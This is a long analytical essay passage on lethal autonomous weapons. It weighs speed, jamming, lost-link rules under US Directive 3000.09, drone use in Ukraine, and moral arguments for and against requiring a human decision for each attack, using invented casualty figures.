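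A deadline that seems to be set by the attacker can also be partly a result of the defending army's budget. The base with 40 seconds to spare had a sensor that detected drones at 2 kilometers, and one with a range of 10 kilometers would have given its operator 200 seconds. If an army buys short-range sensors and assigns one operator to each battery, people will be too slow. The army may have good reasons for this, since long-range sensors are expensive and low-flying drones are hard to detect.

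### Does a faster enemy force others to follow?

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that requiring human approval can become a serious disadvantage. AI can cut the time needed to observe and make sense of a situation almost to nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person has to decide. An enemy that removes that person can act "orders of magnitude" faster, according to the essay, so the side that keeps human approval must give it up or lose.

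The essay says this is not a general case for autonomy, and its best evidence is about computer security. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it, which fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. An organization that waits several days for someone to approve a repair will often be too late. Unlike a missile strike, though, a bad repair can usually be undone.

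For most planned attacks, the decision is also a small part of the total time. Suppose an army needs 30 minutes to find a target, bring a weapon within range and hit it, including 2 minutes for human review. An enemy that skips the review needs 28 minutes, or 7 percent less. Paul Scharre, whom ARI quotes on this point, also thinks a person can keep authorizing targets for many weapons without much delay, because the weapon already steers itself. The drone crew in Uruzgan had hours to study the convoy before the helicopters attacked.

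A defender can respond to a fast attack without speeding up its own attacks. If an enemy's drones choose their own targets, the defender needs to shoot down the drones quickly, but it has no reason to spend less time deciding whether a building is a barracks.

The essay's argument works better for duels, in which each side can destroy the other and the first shot usually wins. If two warships detect each other at the same moment and one needs 5 seconds to fire while the other needs 10, the slower ship may be destroyed before it can fire. An army that expects many such duels will be under real pressure to approve targets in advance.

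But in a duel, machines could also start a war by mistake. Two navies might be patrolling a strait during a crisis when software on one ship mistakes a surveillance drone for an attack and shoots it down. Software on the other navy's ship classifies the gunfire as the start of an attack and launches a missile at the first ship, which fires back. If each response takes 3 seconds, the ships could make five responses in 15 seconds, the most time Cooper allowed a captain for a single decision. Nobody would have had a chance to call the other side, or to doubt the screen as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

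Nobody knows how likely machines are to escalate a conflict. ARI warns that the danger of escalation is greatest where people can't recall a weapon, but it gives no example of machines causing it. The risk seems plausible enough to justify limiting automatic fire to weapons already in flight. Shooting down a missile or drone kills no one aboard, so it gives the other side less reason to retaliate. A person would have to approve any attack on the ship or launcher that fired. The launcher may fire again before that approval comes, but the automatic defense would remain as fast as before.

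Speed is therefore a good reason to use autonomy against groups of fast incoming weapons in their last seconds of flight, where few crewed aircraft are nearby. It is a weaker reason to use it against launchers and other targets that may soon disappear, and almost no reason to use it against buildings or people an army has been watching for hours.

### One approval for many engagements

An operator who can't approve 30 drones one by one might approve them all at once. People can easily misjudge whether this is still human-machine teaming because, as Tan complains, they routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones.

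We can answer this using the directive's distinction between a specific group of targets and a type of target. Suppose the operator has 40 seconds and sees 30 tracks on her screen. She takes 10 seconds to confirm that they are flying in formation from enemy territory and that none matches a known flight, then approves an attack on those 30. She has selected a specific group, so this is teaming, and the interceptors have the remaining 30 seconds. If she instead approves an attack on anything that enters the northern sector in the next hour, she has selected a type of target, so this is full autonomy with a supervisor, even though she uses the same controls.

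The second kind of approval can still be a careful human decision of the sort Horowitz and Deveraux defend. But it depends on a forecast of what will fly through the sector, while the first depends on what is already there. The forecast is fairly reliable for ten minutes over open sea and much less reliable for a day near an airport.

With group approval, she could easily miss a light aircraft when she has only 10 seconds to check the 30 tracks. Her approval also doesn't cover a 31st track that appears after she has pressed the button, so she has to look again.

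## Does jamming make full autonomy necessary?

An operator can check a track and act on it only if she can see it and her commands reach the weapon. Jamming can prevent both, even when she has plenty of time to decide.

### How jamming works

The pilot of a small attack drone depends on two radio links. One carries video from the drone to the pilot's screen, and the other carries commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and a link fails when the noise drowns out the signal at the receiver.

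Near the target, distance favors the jammer. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If a drone is 10 kilometers from its pilot and 500 meters from an equally powerful jammer, the noise it receives is (10,000/500)² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands. The ratio gets worse as the drone closes in. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal when the drone dives. (Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help the pilot, but the example ignores them.)

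A jammer near the drone can block the pilot's commands more easily than the video, because the video receiver is beside the pilot, about as far from the jammer as from the drone. To block the video, the jammer needs more power than the drone's small transmitter, which a jammer on a vehicle can easily supply. If only the commands fail, the pilot may see the drone flying toward a bus and be unable to turn it away.

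Jamming is a problem for Asaro's reply that software good enough for an autonomous weapon could advise a person instead. If the drone's software recognizes a crane truck but jamming has cut the link, the label never reaches the analyst. She can't approve or stop the attack, so AI-assisted human control is not an option for the rest of the flight.

A weak link may still be enough for a person to approve or reject an attack. Steering requires continuous video with little delay, while approval may require only one clear picture and a yes or no. If jamming cut a link to 20 kilobits per second, far too little for video, a 50-kilobyte picture would take 20 seconds to arrive. Software that cropped the picture to the target truck and compressed it to 5 kilobytes would reduce that to 2 seconds. Better perception can therefore let a person keep making the decision after she can no longer steer, although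 the cropped picture might leave out a bus beside the truck.

### Drones in Ukraine

Horowitz says the war in Ukraine showed that armies need AI-enabled weapons because jamming can disrupt remotely piloted ones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes.

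Terminal guidance is the most direct remedy:

1. While the link works, the pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen.
2. Software follows the marked object from one video frame to the next.
3. If the link fails, the software keeps steering toward that object.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised drones' hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about seven drones per hit without the guidance and between one and two with it.

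These figures are field estimates rather than results of a controlled trial. Watling and Reynolds's figure implies that 20 to 40 percent of drones reached their targets, about twice Bondar's figure for drones without guidance. Better crews may also get the better drones, which would raise those drones' hit rates. The hit rates also count any accurate strike, even one on a crane truck.

Even so, if Bondar's figures are roughly right, terminal guidance recovers most of the effectiveness lost to jamming, and a person still chooses every target. The jamming argument for full autonomy then applies mainly to targets that a person can't pick out before the link fails.

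Fiber-optic drones reduce that remainder further. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, and video and commands travel through the cable as light, so radio noise doesn't affect them. Both sides in Ukraine use such drones. But the spool adds weight, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the range, typically to 10 or 20 kilometers for the models common in 2025. These drones therefore work well near the front line but can't reach a launcher 100 kilometers behind it.

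Some drones may already find their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said a Russian drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. Ukraine could examine captured hardware, but it also had an interest in portraying Russian weapons as dangerous. Examining the hardware can show what a drone is able to do, but not whether a person chose the target on a particular flight.

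Observers on the ground can't easily tell whether a drone chose its own target or a pilot chose it seconds before the strike. In an earlier case, a UN report said that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, might have attacked forces in Libya autonomously in 2020. According to CEPA, a research institute that studies European security, the UN's experts had no evidence that the drone was in autonomous mode, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to order each attack.

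### Four responses to a lost link

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when its link fails. The main options differ in how much time passes between the last human judgment and the strike.

| Response | Last human judgment about the target | Age of that judgment at impact | What better perception changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort or return | None needed, since there is no attack | Not applicable | Helps the drone get home or find a safe place to land |
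| Continue to the chosen target | When the pilot marked it | Seconds, or minutes if the link fails early | Keeps the drone on the right object and may detect new bystanders |
| Use a cable or a resistant link | Just before impact | About a second | Gives the person better advice |
| Search for new targets | Before launch or before the link failed, and only about a type of target | Minutes to hours | Reduces misidentification, but can't supply news from outside |

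A drone that flies at 30 meters per second and loses its link 600 meters from a truck its operator has marked arrives 20 seconds later. Little can change in that time, though a bus may pull up. If the link fails 18 kilometers out, the remaining flight takes ten minutes, and a truck driving at 60 kilometers per hour has moved 10 kilometers. The software must then find the truck again among others, and the operator's choice protects civilians only if the software finds the same truck.

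Some targets, such as parked bombers, stay in place, so an identification still holds minutes later. Few civilian objects resemble a bomber. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones that attacked Russian bombers at their airfields in June 2025 lost their signal and completed the mission using AI along a planned route.

Searching is different because a ceasefire could begin during the search, and no sensor on the weapon would detect it. CEPA writes that the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours within an area and a range of radio frequencies that an operator has set.

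Jamming is often local, so a useful variant of the first option is for the drone to film a possible target, fly back until the link returns, send the picture and wait for an answer. This takes time and battery power, and the target may leave. But if the target is slow or parked, an AI-assisted human can still make the decision after a delay of a few minutes.

An army must also consider how the enemy could exploit its choice. If drones abort whenever they lose the link, the enemy can protect any target with a cheap jammer. If they start searching for targets instead, the enemy can remove human approval by jamming the link, and might want to if it has convincing decoys. It could also jam satellite navigation or imitate its signals, so that a drone confined to one valley mistakes another valley for it.

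### The American lost-link rule

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for degraded or lost communications. In that event, the weapon could not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". It could continue to the marked truck but could not look for another.

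The 2023 version omits that sentence, but the Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to search for new targets after losing its link would therefore be an autonomous weapon, at least in that mode. Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that any weapon with an autonomous mode now needs senior review unless another exemption applies. A software update that adds "search if jammed" to a drone with terminal guidance would normally trigger this review, even if nobody ever used the new mode.

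The change may be small in practice, because senior officials could already approve weapons that fell outside the old rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new directive did not radically alter the old policy. But the old sentence specified what the weapon must not do when its link failed, while the definition depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do. For a drone that picks a new target by mistake, the 2023 text relies on general requirements to test weapons and minimize failures. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes.

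The directive requires a weapon to break off or get further input only when it can't stay within its commander's limits. An autonomous weapon that loses its link may therefore carry on if it stays within those limits.

The directive's wording may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In a letter a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) raised the risks of a hasty revision, including one that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A revision could restore the lost-link sentence with little effect on terminal guidance, which the sentence always allowed.

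Fiber-optic drones may be exempt from the directive. It does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and its examples include wire-guided ones. A drone that a pilot steers by cable until impact seems to qualify. The exemption is harder to justify if the drone also has software that takes over when the cable breaks.

### Compared with what?

When a link works, the fair comparison for an autonomous weapon is a person using the same AI. If no link or cable is possible and a person can't choose the target beforehand, the army has to compare the autonomous attack with whatever else it would do, such as holding fire or shelling the area.

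Imagine a howitzer that will kill an average of 0.5 civilians if it survives the day. The army knows roughly where it is but can't keep a link to a drone there. The table gives the expected civilian deaths for each choice. (All the figures are invented.)

| Place and choice | Chance of destroying the howitzer | Deaths from the attack | Later deaths from the howitzer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
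| Fields, hold fire | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fields, shelling | 50% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Fields, autonomous drone | 80% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Town, hold fire | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Town, shelling | 50% | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Town, autonomous drone | 60% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The autonomous drone is the best choice for civilians in the fields. In the town, it is much better for them than shelling but worse than holding fire. Defenders who compare the drone with shelling and critics who compare it with holding fire will therefore both have correct figures.

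The disagreement is then about what the army would really do without the drone. If there is a probability *q* that it would shell the town and otherwise it would hold fire, the drone saves lives on average only if

4.25*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 1.2

which means that *q* must be above about 19 percent. An army that often shells towns would pass this test easily. But shelling that is expected to kill four civilians for the sake of one howitzer may well be disproportionate and therefore illegal, and an army can't justify a weapon by comparing it with an attack it has no right to make.

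In the town, the drone would do better than holding fire if better perception cut the deaths from its attack from 1.0 to below 0.3, with the same chance of success. Even without better perception, the drone in the table is the better choice if the howitzer would otherwise kill more than about 1.7 civilians, because the attack would then save more lives elsewhere than it takes in the town. This comparison leaves out whether it matters that the people killed are not the people saved.

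Real armies would have to estimate all these numbers, and an autonomous drone's error rate in a town is probably the hardest to estimate. They also could not assume that a small, cheap drone perceives as well as the software an analyst uses at headquarters. CEPA notes that onboard AI needs computing power and battery capacity, which designers must trade against range, payload and cost.

The case for autonomy is strongest where little else resembles the target, whether or not there is jamming. CEPA expected autonomous targeting to remain mostly in missions such as attacks on air defenses and air combat. Armies also expect heavy jamming in these missions, so autonomy is easiest to justify in much of the work for which they need it. It is harder to justify against a pickup truck in a contested town, even under heavy jamming, because other vehicles there may look the same.

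### Will the permission spread?

Critics who accept all of this can still object that permission to use full autonomy in jammed areas will lead to its use elsewhere. Nearly every front line has some jamming, so a commander can usually describe an area as jammed. Once an army has put the autonomy software on every drone, using it takes only a change of settings.

*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) offers a historical precedent. At the start of the First World War, warships were supposed to stop and search merchant ships and make sure their crews were safe before sinking them. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to attack. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone and began sinking merchant ships without warning. One of its submarines sank the liner *Lusitania* that May, killing more than 1,100 civilians. Germany restricted the attacks after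 the outcry but lifted the restrictions in 1917. The United States supported treaties between the wars that tried to restore the old rules, then waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan in the Second World War.

The parallel is close in one respect. Submarines could still search ships, but doing so had become dangerous, and navies under pressure stopped searching them. Flying a drone back for approval would also still be possible, but it would take more time and more drones.

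In Bell's other example, permission to strike widened without any such obstacle. American drone strikes first targeted specific, important individuals, then expanded to people whose behavior resembled that of militants, even if nobody knew who they were. Permission can shrink again, but not reliably. The Obama administration later required "near certainty" of avoiding civilian harm outside active war zones, and the first Trump administration relaxed some of the limits.

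The Phalanx is weak evidence that permission for autonomous weapons stays limited. Navies have used it for decades for automatic air defense without giving it targets ashore, but a gun bolted to a ship has few other uses, whereas a drone can fly anywhere. Permission for automatic defenses has also grown. Scharre notes that the 2012 exemption for supervised defenses assumed people would be beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that defend a base from a different location. If jamming cuts the link to one of those, there may be nobody close enough to switch it off.

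Pressure for fewer limits also comes from outside the battlefield, as in one dispute that was not about jammed areas. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Allowing an autonomous strike on an air-defense radar in an empty valley may make a later strike in a town more likely, and the table of expected deaths leaves out that risk. This does not make the strike in the valley wrong in itself. Bell takes the history seriously but would still allow limited autonomous responses when communications are unavailable, under strict conditions programmed in advance.

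Those conditions should not depend on jamming alone, since the enemy controls it and commanders can exaggerate it. Besides a lost link, an army could require a permitted area, a short time limit and a type of target that civilians don't own. It could also track what share of its attacks took place without individual approval. If that share rose while jamming stayed the same, commanders would be applying the permission more broadly. Most attack drones destroy their own records on impact, but the pilot's station can still log when each link failed.

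## If the machine alone were more accurate, should a human still decide?

An army might want to drop individual approval for a reason that has nothing to do with jamming, which is that people could be making the results worse. Suppose long trials show this for attacks on missile launchers. In about 1,000 attacks, the machine alone wrongly hits 4 trucks. Officers with the same AI stop 1 of those attacks but order 7 on trucks that the machine had rejected, so they wrongly hit 10. If each wrongful engagement kills one civilian, the human decision costs six lives. (These numbers are invented.)

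If the army let officers refuse attacks but not order any that the machine has rejected, wrongful engagements would fall to 3. But if the officers also refused to attack 35 real launchers, and one in five of those later killed a civilian, the policy would add seven deaths and prevent one. Human decisions would still lead to six more deaths than the machine alone.

Asaro's idea of using the software as an adviser doesn't help here, because the officers already have its advice. The remaining disagreement is a moral one about whether having a human decide is worth the civilian deaths that result.

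### A duty to decide

Asaro treats whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions well enough as an empirical question and whether it ought to make them at all as a moral one. He thinks any automated process, "even if measurably better than human performance", needs human review before it may start using lethal force.

Asaro draws part of his argument from the courts. No law foresees every situation, so somebody has to ask whether a rule fits the case, and the accused has a right to challenge both the rule and its application. Asaro thinks replacing judges with software would destroy this right, however few mistakes the software made.

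He also argues that officers can delegate the use of force to subordinates, who then become responsible for using it properly, but not to a machine, which can't be responsible for anything. And he reads the law of war as requiring attackers to think about the lives they may take, as well as to reach the right answer. A machine could reach the same answer as a conscientious officer without considering anyone's life.

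The comparison with courts is the weakest part of this argument. A defendant gets a hearing, but the law lets a gunner shell an enemy trench without considering anyone in it individually. Heller makes a similar point about bombers at 25,000 feet and about artillery that fires back at guns located by radar. Asaro could answer that the gunner has at least thought about the people in the trench as a group, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to attack launchers in one valley for ten minutes has also thought about the people there as a group. The gunner and the commander differ mostly in how much they know about who is there.

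It is also unclear how the duty benefits the people who die because of it. When an officer mistakes a crane truck for a launcher, a human does decide to fire on the driver, but the officer believes the target is a missile crew. The driver would probably have preferred a machine that was less likely to kill him. Asaro could say that the driver can't waive the duty, but then he needs some other reason why it outweighs the driver's life.

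Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit and humanitarian practitioner, is equally firm in ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), but mainly about attacks on people. He argues that humans must keep meaningful control over any weapon that attacks people, and he wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. Such a treaty could still allow automatic defenses against missiles, where requiring human approval can lead to the most deaths. Attacks on missile launchers are a harder case because launchers have crews.

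### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law better than people do. They object to them anyway:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires them to.
2. A soldier with an enemy in her sights can therefore decide not to shoot, whether out of pity, on principle or on a whim.
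3. This freedom is part of human dignity. It lets the soldier remain someone who makes choices, and it lets her enemy hope to be spared.
4. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its criteria, so neither of them has this freedom or hope any longer.
5. Such a weapon therefore destroys something valuable even if it never breaks the law.

Their main example comes from George Orwell. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, he saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. The man was a lawful target, and a machine that applied the law perfectly could have killed him. Better perception wouldn't have saved him, because identifying him as a lawful target would have been correct.

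Shany and Shereshevsky also worry that machines could make war much deadlier without breaking the law. Armies have never used all the force the law allows, but machines might attack every lawful target.

This argument demands less than Asaro's. It requires only that someone can stop the attack, so a human on the loop is enough. An officer could leave identification entirely to the machine and refuse only when she wanted to spare someone. She would add no wrongful engagements and let few launchers escape, so in the example, nearly all of the six lives would be saved. (She would still need a working link, enough time, and a picture that showed her the man and not just a label.)

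A commander can also show restraint in advance, for instance by setting a weapon to ignore soldiers on foot. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. A rule against attacking people on foot would not require such imitation. It would have saved the man with the trousers, but also every other soldier in the trench, and a losing army would soon drop it.

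### How reliable is mercy?

Shany and Shereshevsky build on the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus and the former UN investigator Christof Heyns, who made an earlier version of this argument. Heller had already answered that version in 2023.

Heller thinks mercy is too rare to count for much. He cites statistics from the Vietnam War that about 90 percent of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. Much modern killing also happens from too far away for anyone to see the details that might prompt mercy. A person attacked from that distance can't tell whether a human or a machine fired, so Heller doubts that the difference matters to the victim.

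Heller also questions whether mercy is always good. At Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't realized he was exposed. They scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the German could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a spared soldier may go on to kill others, and that an army defending its country could lose if enough of its soldiers held their fire.

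People can disobey an illegal order, but they don't always do so. Heller cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. If engineers could build a weapon that never attacked anyone it recognized as a civilian, he thinks it would improve on soldiers in this respect. But a government that wants to massacre civilians could leave out the safeguard, and the weapon would then carry out any order to attack them.

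Heller's figures show that mercy is unusual, but Shany and Shereshevsky's argument doesn't depend on how common it is. They value the soldier's ability to choose, whatever the soldier chooses. It is harder to say how many lives that ability is worth if people almost never use it to show mercy.

Suppose each of the 1,000 attacks targets a single enemy soldier, and the officers spare 1 in 100 out of pity. Ten soldiers live, but the officers' extra mistakes still kill six civilians. If a soldier's life counts as much as a civilian's, leaving the decision to the officers saves four lives on balance, unless the ten soldiers later kill four or more people. But many people would give the civilians' lives more weight, because the civilians took no part in the fighting.

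### Certifying the weapon instead of controlling each attack

Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". He takes the idea from Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, who proposed it in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It has two layers. First, people decide that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Second, they establish that the weapon can find and attack such a target better than people can.

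Heller prefers that people make their decisions before an attack rather than during it. People who program a weapon or plan its mission can work slowly, argue with colleagues and consider alternatives. People who supervise an attack are short of time, and they may trust the machine too much or too little.

Cummings gives an example of what can go wrong under time pressure. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on a nearby radar plane had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15s didn't know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

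But Cummings's other example, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, counts against Heller. Teams of analysts usually have days or weeks to plan such strikes, but in this case they still supplied the wrong coordinates. The outdated record that led to the Minab school strike had also been in the database for years. Decisions made calmly in advance still depend on the information behind them. Cummings accepts that planners make mistakes but says it is clear who is accountable for them. Eight months after the Minab strike, this was still not clear to the public, because the Pentagon had not released its findings.

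Certification would therefore have to cover the target lists as well as the weapon. For the weapon, Cummings wants rigorous tests showing that it beats people in similar circumstances at identifying the target, responding to unexpected events and obeying the rules of engagement. She also wants it to resist hacking. The manufacturer and the armed service would have to prove all this under international standards that don't exist yet. She would also end the legal protection that American arms makers have when their weapons cause accidents.

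These tests would require many attacks. Suppose AI-assisted officers make 10 wrongful engagements in 1,000 attacks, and the army wants to be 95 percent confident that the weapon makes fewer. A weapon that completes 300 test attacks without an error meets this standard. But a weapon whose true rate is 4 in 1,000 would do so only about 30 percent of the time, so it would usually fail the test despite being much better than the officers. With 2,000 attacks and up to 12 errors allowed, the same weapon would pass about 94 percent of the time. The army would also have to count missed launchers, since a weapon that never fires makes no wrongful engagements.

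The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. In 2019 Cummings wrote that engineers didn't know how to predict when image-recognition software would fail, particularly in new situations. The software has improved a lot since then, but an enemy will still try to create situations the testers didn't think of. The army would have to repeat the tests after major software updates and whenever the enemy changed its disguises.

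Cummings is also willing to refuse certification. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls for a ban on using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to guide or control any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (false outputs that it presents as fact). She wants to know when a system will fail as well as how often, so a weapon with a low error rate could still fail her test if nobody could predict which targets it would get wrong.

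### Responsible, or only to blame?

With certification, nobody would approve individual attacks, so nobody would answer for approving them. But approving an attack doesn't always make a person meaningfully responsible for it.

An officer who has 45 seconds, a blurred image and the label "launcher" can refuse to attack, but she can't check the label. If she authorizes the attack and the target turns out to be a crane, an inquiry may well name her as the person who authorized it. But she could have avoided the mistake only by refusing every target that looked like this one. If she had a choice, she may be at fault for accepting a job she couldn't do properly. The people who designed the job are more at fault, because they gave it to her knowing she wouldn't be able to check.

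Asaro largely agrees. He says we tend to hold people less responsible for decisions they had to make quickly and without enough information, and he considers it unethical to design a system that puts them in that position. By his standard, an army can't meet the duty of human review just by adding an approval button.

Shany and Shereshevsky set a less demanding standard, under which an officer who usually defers to the AI keeps her agency as long as she could refuse. They argue that soldiers often act under heavy pressure from comrades and superiors, and the law still holds them criminally responsible. Being able to refuse is enough for mercy, because an officer can trust the label "launcher" completely and still choose to spare the crew, but it doesn't make her responsible for whether the label is right.

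Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems* that a person who launches an autonomous weapon can have more control than one who approves a machine's recommendations. He compares the weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 72 degrees controls the temperature, even though the device determines when the heating comes on. Wood calls such systems "will-extending".

His military example is a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can send it to an area without farms or building sites, or use it at night, when the bulldozers are parked. He can also limit how far it flies and require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks. The weapon has done what he wanted if it destroys the tanks in that area, but he is responsible if it hits a bulldozer, because he knew this could happen and took the risk.

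Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, which people allow to decide for them. He thinks decision-support systems often have this effect, because the recommendation comes first and influences everything the person thinks afterward. Someone who simply defers to it has stopped acting as a moral agent, even though no attack can happen without her.

This describes the officer with 45 seconds well, but Wood compares a careful commander with a careless approver. A commander can also launch an autonomous weapon into an area that software recommended, without asking what else might be there. An analyst with ten minutes and a second source can use a recommendation without accepting it automatically. Wood accepts that design and training greatly affect how decision support is used. They matter for autonomous weapons too, but he assumes that the users of those weapons are competent and act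 in good faith.

Wood's argument also depends on users knowing how a weapon is likely to fail. He compares unpredictable AI to a grenade. Nobody can foresee exactly where a grenade's fragments will go, but soldiers know roughly how far they fly. A commander doesn't know even roughly what mistakes an AI will make unless somebody has tested it thoroughly, so his kind of control requires something like Cummings's certification.

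If the commander has those test results, his responsibility is easier to establish than the officer's. If he orders 500 attacks with a weapon that errs 4 times in 1,000, he should expect about two wrongful engagements. He can't claim afterward that he didn't foresee them, so his only defense is that the attacks were worth that risk, and others can judge whether he was right.

Critics often say that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to punish for war crimes. Heller replies that this counts against the weapons only if holding someone accountable is harder with them than with soldiers. Even if it is, accountability would be a weak reason to accept six more deaths. Punishing an officer may deter later mistakes, but if it prevented enough of them, her review would no longer increase deaths.

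### How many deaths would each side accept?

| | Extra civilian deaths accepted for a human decision | What the author says about the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro | No stated limit | No level of machine performance would change the requirement |
| Shany and Shereshevsky | Some | The requirement could give way if machines "dramatically out-perform" people |
| Heller | None | A machine need only follow the law as well as soldiers do |
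| Cummings, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* | Few or none | A machine must first prove "significantly better" against moving or newly discovered targets |

Wood doesn't belong in the table, because he argues only that autonomous weapons can be under human control, not that armies should use them.

None of these authors gives a number, but Heller quotes one from the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds. They say a fall in civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 in a conflict "might very well override" their objection. That leaves open whether a fall from 10,000 to 9,000, or from 10 to 4, would be enough. Heller also quotes Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, who say that no improvement in technology could override the demands of human dignity.

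Heller admits that he can't refute this view, because people either accept its premises or don't. But he can ask those who hold it to acknowledge the harm it would allow. Anyone who would keep the human decision regardless of the harm to civilians should be willing to say that they would let 9,000 more be killed or injured to keep it. If they wouldn't, they also have a limit, and the disagreement is about where to set it.

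Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that an army could argue for an exception in the legal review of new weapons that Additional Protocol I already requires of states, by showing that the improvement makes up for the loss of human choice. For this to work, the review would have to include the expected number of wrongful engagements with and without a human decision, and how many extra deaths the state would accept to keep that decision.

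Six extra deaths in 1,000 attacks seem too many to accept for the sake of a human decision when the targets are launchers, because an officer looking at a truck from above will rarely see a reason to show mercy. The human decision has more value in attacks on individual soldiers, who may be running away or half-dressed. It is also much harder to show that a machine is more accurate in those attacks, because telling a fighter from a farmer takes more than recognizing a vehicle.
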